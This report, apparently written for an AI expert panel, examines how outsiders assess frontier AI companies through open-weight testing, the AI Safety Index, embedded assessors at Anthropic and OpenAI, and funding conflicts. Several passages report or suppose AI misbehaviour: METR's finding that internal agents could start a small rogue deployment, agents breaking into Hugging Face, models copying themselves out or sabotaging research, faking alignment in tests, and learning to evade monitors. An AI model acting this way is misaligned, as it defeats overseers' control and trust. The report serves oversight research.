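Outsiders have the most freedom with open-weight models, because the developers publish the numerical parameters anyone needs to run them. Researchers can test such a model on their own computers as often as their budget allows, alter it and examine its internal workings. The developer cannot withdraw access or insist on seeing the results first.

METR published three reports of this kind in 2025, each marked "No company involvement". The February report covered V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the March report covered DeepSeek's R1. The June report covered DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen models. METR did not have to negotiate with a Chinese company, which matters for a panel that wants to assess developers in countries where it has few contacts.

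However, this is a small part of METR's work. Of the fifteen reports it lists on individual models or small groups of models, it wrote twelve in partnership with developers, including all those listed since June 2025.

Closed models are harder to examine because outsiders normally reach them through a public service with the company's safeguards on. If the model refuses to help with a dangerous task, a tester may not know whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards blocked it. Companies can give invited testers a less restricted version. Google DeepMind, for example, reports that it removed the relevant safeguards for outside testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

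A panel can learn something about a closed system by measuring it carefully. One of the studies listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* timed how long four frontier models took to start answering as the text given to them grew longer. The delay grew with the square of the text's length for two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, so doubling the text would eventually make the wait about four times as long. It grew almost in proportion to the length for two Claude models. Such differences may offer clues about how companies build and run their models, but they don't help a panel judge whether a model would disobey its users.

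The models that outsiders can examine most freely are not the most capable. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model at hacking tasks in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A panel that relied on open-weight models would therefore get a detailed but outdated picture of the risks. That picture would still be useful, because anyone who wants to misuse these models can get them, and nobody can recall them.

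### The AI Safety Index

A panel can judge the companies instead of testing their models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has seven outside experts grade AI companies on their safety practices. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covered nine companies in the United States, China and Europe.

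The reviewers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. Institute staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and protects whistleblowers. They drew on companies' own documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. The staff also gave the reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by Western disclosure habits.

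The institute sent each company 35 questions about matters that public documents often omit. Five answered, but for the first time since the Index began, xAI did not.

Each reviewer then graded the companies from A+ to F on the subjects they knew best, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each of six areas, then averaged those six results to get an overall score. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for two of the six areas.

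| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the questionnaire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D | No |
| xAI | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | No |

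The industry's weakest area was "existential safety", meaning readiness to manage extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers called the companies' efforts in this area "entirely inadequate". They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their systems approached certain danger levels. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took this as a sign that voluntary safety commitments were eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

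The reviewers also gave each company specific advice. They told OpenAI, for instance, to remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisers. They criticised companies' military work too, which is outside the UN panel's mandate.

The grades are less reliable than the rankings make them look. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. A company could therefore get a worse grade than it deserves because it is secretive, or a better one because it writes impressive policies that it then ignores. Uneven documentation also makes the grades less reliable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically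 list the ways people might misuse their systems.

All five companies that answered the questionnaire finished above the four that did not. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, but that probably explains little of the gap. Z.ai, which answered, scored 0.88 out of a possible 4.3, and Alibaba, which did not, scored 0.87. Companies that take safety more seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it.

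Critics have also questioned what the grades measure. One reviewer objected that the section on current harms was "not a fully representative assessment", because it relied heavily on benchmarks and documented incidents. The institute agreed that this probably understated the harm and promised to cover more of it in future editions. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) warned readers not to treat the scores as certificates of how safely particular models perform in use.

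The Future of Life Institute's own views create another difficulty. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company that thinks this is bad policy loses credit for disagreeing. In 2026 the institute also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States, and some reviewers lead advocacy groups. The institute responds to such concerns in its description of the method, saying it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest and left the grading to them.

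The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C+ reflects seven similar opinions or a sharp split. The institute could publish the spread of grades without naming the reviewers.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outside methods work best on what companies release or publish, but loss of control could begin with a model that a company has never released. Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and the company restricted access to it. The public got a successor with added safeguards in June 2026. Researchers without special access could not test the original model during the months when its abilities worried governments most.

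Employees may use a model long before customers can. In response to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that outside safety tests of the model it reported on had finished only after the model was broadly deployed within the company. An AI agent working there may be able to reach source code, research systems and other models that an ordinary customer's chatbot cannot. Asked what testing it requires before internal use, OpenAI wrote that a capable enough model with a tendency to copy itself out of the company or sabotage its research could plausibly succeed. The questionnaire made this admission public, but OpenAI chose what to disclose and nobody outside the company could check it.

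OpenAI also said it watches for such behaviour with a second AI model, which reviews the full record of what internal coding agents do, including their written reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. Neither the reviewers nor the institute could test how often this monitoring fails. The Index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in early July, days before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's answer may have been accurate, because it described the monitoring of ordinary coding work, and the agents in the July incident were in cybersecurity training and evaluations. But readers of the Index could not have known about this difference or why it mattered.

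Outsiders probably learned so much about that incident because it had a victim outside OpenAI. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, the public would have depended on the company to reveal it. Such near misses are some of the best evidence about loss of control, because they show what agents do when they have real opportunities. A panel that hears only about the ones that affect other companies will underestimate how common they are.

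METR has proposed three subjects on which the public needs more evidence from inside companies: what internal incidents show about misaligned behaviour, whether agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI. The third affects how much time people have to respond. If AI is making a company's research much faster, the gap in capability between its internal and released models may widen, and outside tests will go out of date sooner.

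Evidence on misalignment is the easiest for outsiders to misread, because training can remove the visible signs of a problem without removing its cause. If a company catches its agents cheating and trains them until it sees no more cheating, the agents may have become more honest, or they may have learned to cheat in ways the company's monitors miss. An outside tester would see a well-behaved model in either case, and would need records of what the company saw before and during the training to tell which had happened.

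## What happens when AI companies let outside assessors in?

Assessors who work inside an AI company can learn things that outsiders can't, such as how its unreleased models behave and how well its staff monitor them. But the company decides what they see and usually has some control over what they publish. METR and a few other organisations made four such arrangements in 2026, on very different terms.

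In May METR published its Frontier Risk Report on AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In August METR and Redwood Research reported on the Hugging Face incident after visiting OpenAI. Anthropic announced in October that it had brought in six METR staff as embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* of 16 November describes the most recent agreements, which cover four organisations.

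| | Frontier Risk Report (May) | Hugging Face investigation (August) | METR at Anthropic (October) | OpenAI's four assessors (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Agents that four companies use internally | One incident | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | A different subject for each assessor |
| Duration | One-month assessment window | Six days on site | Ongoing since October | Six weeks for one assessor, four months for another |
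| Material seen | The best internal models, their written reasoning, and information the companies supplied | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, with three exclusions | Selected models, training records and test results |
| Redaction right | Any non-public information about the company | Unclear | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions |
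| Veto | None, but a company could withdraw silently | Unclear | None | Varies; one assessor may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Payment | None to METR | None to METR | None to METR | None to two of the four; unclear for the others |

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR assessed whether AI agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It asked what harm the agents were able to do (means), whether they might attempt it (motive), and whether they could succeed despite the companies' safeguards (opportunity). METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust.

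Much of the evidence could only have come from the companies. METR's staff had access to each company's most capable internal models and to their raw chains of thought, which are the notes a model writes before it answers. The companies also described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, so it did not have to wait for a product launch and could consider models that only employees had used.

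METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The attack on Hugging Face came in July, two months after the report. It makes the forecast harder to dismiss, but it doesn't prove METR right, because the agents involved were not doing ordinary company work.

Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit its evaluation reports to companies for approval. In this pilot, the companies had no such power over the public report, though they had other ways to influence it. A company could leave without METR telling the public, as long as the company had not yet approved the use of its non-public information. The four companies METR names all stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth joined and left. A company with something to hide would have had the most reason to leave, so silent exits can make an industry look safer than it is.

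The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It did not flag the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims. At the top of the report, METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from the redactions it describes. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they usually get less assurance than that.

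### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation covered much less ground in much more detail, tracing how OpenAI's agents had worked together on the attack.

The three investigators had six days for about 1,300 records. Even if all three worked every day, that meant around 70 records per person per day, which helps explain why they relied so heavily on AI agents for the analysis. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

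Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, calls the result "not exactly a complete study". That criticism is fair, but the public would know far less about how the agents cooperated if OpenAI had not opened its records. A more serious weakness is that the investigators could return only when OpenAI invited them. If the company had refused a third visit, they would have had to publish using data they knew was incomplete.

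### METR's staff at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone furthest in treating outside assessors like employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

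The METR team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. The first two exclusions probably matter little for assessing catastrophic risk. Architecture could matter more, since a model's design can affect whether people can read its reasoning. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with its competitors might leak architectural details. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company generally tries to share these details, after an internal review, when the need is strong enough.

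METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. These terms are a considerable improvement on those for the Frontier Risk Report, because a company that hides too much now risks a public complaint.

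Confidentiality limits who can use the embedded team's evidence. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. An expert panel would have to wait for METR to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to spot dangerous risks early. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority and a bank cannot send them away, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have it there.

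METR is also the only organisation with this level of access. Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, and only those in the second and third can publish without its approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier, so it needs Anthropic's permission to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, so Anthropic has the most control over outside findings about one of the most catastrophic risks. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

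These terms came out of hard negotiation. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of any limits on access.

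Outside evaluators have already drawn attention to what happens inside AI companies. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, cites a recent report about Anthropic's use of AI to significantly speed up model development. The report raised concerns about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

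### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Two months later OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their separate tasks, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), describes them at greater length.

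Apollo Research has the longest announced stay, with six people at OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. It will begin with four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo plans two public reports, each listing the questions it could not assess. If its team works full time, it will spend a combined 500 or so working days at OpenAI, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigators.

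METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It can sample saved versions of the model from different points in the run, as well as records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors flagged, which outside testers do not have. METR recently helped stress-test OpenAI's monitoring and expects to assess it again.

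Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives a start date of early December, so the work should end in mid-January 2027.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, differs from the others. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be valuable for safety, but it is closer to consulting than to independent assessment.

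None of this amounts to the access that Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. An employee who could not see what colleagues were discussing would struggle to do an ordinary job, and assessors have the harder task of finding out what went wrong in other people's work.

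OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its announcement linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the accord, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. He still welcomes the programme because he considers the assessors credible and the questions important. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, after their pilot. Its details are not final, but they will show more clearly than the pilot whether OpenAI is keeping Altman's pledge.

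OpenAI also has more control over what its assessors publish than Anthropic has over what METR publishes. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only about released models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The directors may therefore learn from Transluce that an internal model is dangerous, but the public and any outside panel would not.

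Companies can also exert control by delaying the publication of assessors' findings. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September include time to fix problems before findings are published. That makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but much less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, since nobody becomes safer while the company prepares its response.

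### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can tell assessors where to look, but a dispute at OpenAI may have made some employees more reluctant to. In early October the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The three say OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that the company said it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He said he had never shared OpenAI's intellectual property. In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking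 openly.

OpenAI denies this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They added that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also reported that the company was defending its decision.

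Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed people said the alleged misconduct involved giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further than that. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders cannot check either account.

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of four assessors. The rules for those assessors still make informal contact difficult. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee who wants to report a manager's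 mistake in confidence would still have good reason to keep quiet.

Apollo also cannot freely use what approved employees tell it. If an engineer says that a monitoring system failed for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule reasonably protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that may embarrass it.

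### How the terms compare with the minimum conditions

On 18 September, before either company had announced its embedded programme, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, as well as people from METR and Transluce, all signing in a personal capacity. The letter sets out five conditions:

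- Evaluators should be independent of the company, disclose conflicts of interest and control their own reports.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings, and redactions should be limited in time and purpose.
- Companies should not be able to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.
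- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work.

METR comes close to meeting the condition on independence in all three of its published or continuing projects, because it takes no money from AI companies. Transluce is also unpaid, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Goodfire's position is harder to reconcile with the letter. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is awkward for an assessor to evaluate a possible buyer. Anthropic's work with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, also raises questions about commercial ties.

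OpenAI does best on the number of assessors, with four organisations that bring different expertise, whereas only METR has full access at Anthropic. However, OpenAI's assessors mostly study different things, so readers will rarely see whether two of them reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

Anthropic's terms for METR are the strongest on openness. The letter would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety, and Anthropic's narrow categories are consistent with those limits. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information", which could cover nearly anything an embedded assessor learns. The Frontier Risk Report, which METR published four months before the letter, had a similar weakness. Transluce makes up for some of the breadth of OpenAI's terms by promising to report which access requests OpenAI approved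 or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

Protection from retaliation looks weakest. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. But its published terms include no promise by OpenAI not to sue or withhold future access over an unwelcome report. METR's outside donors give it some protection, since a company that ended the relationship could not also cut METR's income.

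No arrangement fully meets the letter's condition on access. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest, but it excludes the company's model architecture. The letter allows exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties, but not for a company's own architecture. The Hugging Face investigators had six days with records that OpenAI had assembled, and OpenAI's new assessors must request anything outside their agreed scope.

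### Access is not evidence

Even complete access would not guarantee a reliable assessment. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, could open OpenAI's records but had too little time to read them all themselves. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) considers how to ensure that outside access produces useful results.

Assessors also need to be able to recognise misleading results. Anthropic lists this among its requirements for evaluators and gives the example of a model that pretends to be aligned during a test. Even with four months of access, an assessor who only saw such a model behave well would learn very little about what it would do unobserved.

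Redactions can also remove the evidence for a published conclusion. Readers must then decide whether to trust the assessor, much as they would with an expert panel. A second organisation with the same access could check the work, but companies have rarely arranged for that.

### Why an assessor might be too mild

An assessor who needs a company's permission to come back has a reason not to offend it. This can influence even assessors who care only about public safety. Suppose an assessor has a damaging but minor finding and thinks that publishing it carries a one-in-five chance of losing next year's access. If next year's visit might uncover something much more dangerous, leaving out the minor finding can look like the responsible choice. After several such choices, the public will have a more favorable view of the company than the assessor does.

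METR is unusually frank about this pressure. It says the need for good working relationships influenced the design of the Frontier Risk Report, including the silent exit option, and made it slower to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful assessor might drop such claims anyway, but readers cannot tell how often concern for the relationship also played a part. METR stands by its conclusions.

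Its staff also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, which is a loss for a government that wants to know which developer has the weakest safeguards. The AI Safety Index is freer to compare companies and ranks them by name, but its reviewers have far less inside information.

The same pressure affects the terms that assessors accept. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter calling for access equal to that of senior employees. Eight weeks later, Transluce announced a pilot that gave it far less access. The pilot offered Transluce a chance to learn something and ask for more in 2027, though OpenAI might come to treat the weaker terms as normal. If Transluce had refused, it would have kept to its standards, but the public would have learned nothing about OpenAI's tests.

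Companies need assessors too, which gives the assessors some power. Anthropic has publicly promised that METR can publish without the company's approval, and METR is its only evaluator with full access, so people would notice if Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report. OpenAI, by contrast, has four assessors and could drop one while still saying that it had three. Employing several assessors brings in more expertise, but it also lets a company favour the least critical ones, unless someone else chooses the assessors or they have a right to return.

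An outside panel could reduce the pressure by publishing the comparisons and criticisms that embedded assessors avoid. It would not need an invitation from any company, so it could name both a developer that refused access and one that had granted it, and ask why they differed. But it would still depend on the embedded assessors for much of its evidence, and would have to judge how much they had left out.

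## Do funders shape the findings?

Who paid for an assessment often predicts its conclusions. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, covered 106 reviews of research on breathing other people's tobacco smoke. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The reviewers were judging much the same published research, as members of an AI panel would.

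A tobacco company could pay people who already agreed with it, so this doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind. A funder can influence a panel in four ways. It can choose the question, so that awkward subjects never come up, or choose the people, so that the answer is predictable. It can change the text before publication. It can also withdraw its funding, and a panel that fears this may soften a report without being asked. A funder that promises never to edit a report can still use the other three methods.

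### The Health Effects Institute

Since 1980 the Health Effects Institute in Boston has taken money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates air pollution, and the motor industry, which has to pay for cleaner engines. These sponsors have opposing interests, and each typically provides about half of the core budget. The institute's first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor.

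The institute divides its scientific work between two committees of outside experts. The Research Committee selects and oversees studies. The Review Committee plays no part in choosing or running a study, so it has no reason to defend one. It examines each finished report and writes a commentary on the strengths and weaknesses, which the institute publishes with the study. The institute's policy is to publish the results of all the work it funds, whether or not they suit the sponsors. The sponsors do advise on the research plan, so they keep some influence over which questions are studied.

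The hardest test of this system came after two studies linked fine particles in the air to early death. Harvard's Six Cities Study followed about 8,000 adults and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A second study, based on American Cancer Society records of about 550,000 adults, found a 17% difference between the most and least polluted areas. The Environmental Protection Agency relied on both studies when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data, but the Harvard researchers had promised their participants confidentiality and refused to release it.

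Harvard and the Cancer Society instead let the institute arrange an independent check. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and appointed a separate expert panel to oversee it. Krewski's team received the confidential records, checked samples of them against the original questionnaires and death certificates, and repeated the calculations. *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study* (2000) reported increases of 28% and 18%, almost the same as the original results.

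The team then tried other statistical models and added factors that the first researchers had left out. The link between particles and deaths generally held up. But the team also found that the risk was higher among people with less education, and that sulphur dioxide was strongly associated with deaths too.

One of the institute's sponsors would have welcomed weaker results, and the other had already based a regulation on the existing ones. Any finding by Krewski would therefore disappoint one of them, which made it difficult to dismiss the answer as bought. The case also matters for AI because outsiders checked confidential evidence without anyone publishing it. Some members of Congress still demanded the raw data for years afterward.

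### The Heartland Institute's climate panel

The physicist Fred Singer, a prominent critic of mainstream climate science, founded the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change, whose name is easy to confuse with the IPCC's. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank near Chicago that campaigns against climate regulation, published the panel's first report, *Nature, Not Human Activity, Rules the Climate*, in 2008.

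Later volumes, called *Climate Change Reconsidered*, copied the IPCC's format, with lead authors, long, heavily referenced chapters and a summary for policymakers. The 2013 volume on physical science, led by Singer, Craig Idso and Robert Carter, concluded that any human influence on the climate was small compared with natural variation. That year, the IPCC judged it extremely likely that people had caused most of the warming since 1950.

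Heartland said that family foundations paid for the series, but it did not name them. Budget documents that leaked in 2012 listed payments of $11,600 a month to Idso and $5,000 a month to Singer. Peter Gleick, a water scientist, had obtained the documents by deception, and Heartland said that another document released with them was forged. Heartland had no need to edit anything because it could predict the conclusions from its choice of authors, whose opinions were already well known.

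The panel never gained much standing among climate scientists. In 2013, Heartland presented a Chinese translation of the panel's reports as a sign of support from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Academy's staff replied that the claim was false and demanded a retraction.

No government appointed the Heartland panel or approved its text. Like the International Panel on Fissile Materials, it had private donors and founders with firm views, so a reader cannot tell the two apart by their structure. A more useful test is whether a panel has ever published something its sponsors would have disliked. The Health Effects Institute has done so, while the Heartland panel's main conclusions all suited its sponsor.

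### The International Panel on the Information Environment

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a newer panel, studies threats to the world's information, including those from social media and AI. It is a registered charity in Zurich and gets most of its money from foundation grants. According to IPIE's *Transparency & Accountability*, the secretariat drafts budgets five years ahead and the trustees approve them. PricewaterhouseCoopers audited the panel's 2024 accounts.

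Funding from technology companies would be the obvious conflict of interest for such a panel. IPIE names no technology companies among its partners, which include the Ford, Knight, Oak and Hewlett foundations. It states that all its income complies with a funding policy, but its account of its finances doesn't give the policy's rule on technology companies, so readers have to infer it from the list of donors.

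IPIE publishes each funder's share of its income but not the amounts. Its chart of the "three largest funders" lists four foundations. IPIE also discloses what it pays staff and contractors, but not whether the scientists on its panels advise social media companies or own shares in them. To show that, it would need to publish each scientist's declaration of interests, as critics have asked the UN's AI panel to do.

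Panels that only read and judge evidence are cheap enough to draw their funding from many sources. The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP) expects its budget to rise from €1.5 million to €2.5 million between 2024 and 2027. IPSP's *Partnership and funding* presents a careful choice of varied funders as the guarantee of the panel's independence. Having varied funders makes it easier to survive the loss of any one donor, but it offers less protection if all the donors want the same answer.

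### Who pays METR?

Testing AI systems costs much more. According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August 2026 that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The figures are not strictly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and bill for use of their models. METR calls the tokens "significant" and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company could hurt METR financially by withdrawing them, because METR would then have to buy tokens or do less work. METR does not state the tokens' value, so outsiders cannot compare this support with its cash income.

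METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At that time, METR was willing to accept donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers.

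METR names many of its supporters, including the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It does not say how much each gave, so a reader cannot tell who provided the $71 million. Another supporter is Schmidt Sciences, founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. METR's ban on company money does not cover donations from people who became rich at a company METR assesses.

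Some of the money comes through pooled funds, which combine many donors' contributions before making a grant. METR's first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a funding scheme housed at TED, the conference organisation. RAND (2024), a research institute, announced that the scheme had committed about $38 million to its joint project with METR. The scheme's backers include the Gates Foundation, the novelist and philanthropist MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation. No single backer could easily punish METR for an unwelcome report. But pooling also makes it harder for outsiders to trace donations, including any that began with an AI company's shares.

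METR may worry less than most nonprofits about losing a donor. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes has said METR struggles more to find researchers than money, and that it has advertised salaries of up to $503,000. An organisation that cannot hire fast enough to spend its income can risk offending a donor. The access that companies give METR would be much harder to replace than a donor.

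A company may also comment on the text of an assessment it did not pay for. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. METR disclosed this and approved the final version.

### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

Anthropic pays one of its other evaluators directly. On 18 September 2026 it announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

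Accenture already had a large stake in Anthropic's success. The two companies had announced a joint business group in December 2025, and TechInformed reported that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude. Accenture is also an anchor member of a partner network in which Anthropic planned to invest $100 million during 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic commits $100M to Claude Partner Network* (2026), a significant portion of the money goes directly to partners for training, sales and marketing.

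If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for some of the work that Accenture's clients use it for, publishing that finding could cost Accenture consulting business as well as the evaluation contract. Faculty's evaluators may be entirely honest, but their employer has a financial interest in a favorable result.

The open letter on minimum conditions for embedded evaluators came out on the same day as Anthropic's announcement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's condition that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Accenture clearly does not meet that condition. The letter does not forbid companies to pay for evaluations, but it does rule out payment that depends on the findings. Nothing suggests that Accenture earns more for a favourable evaluation.

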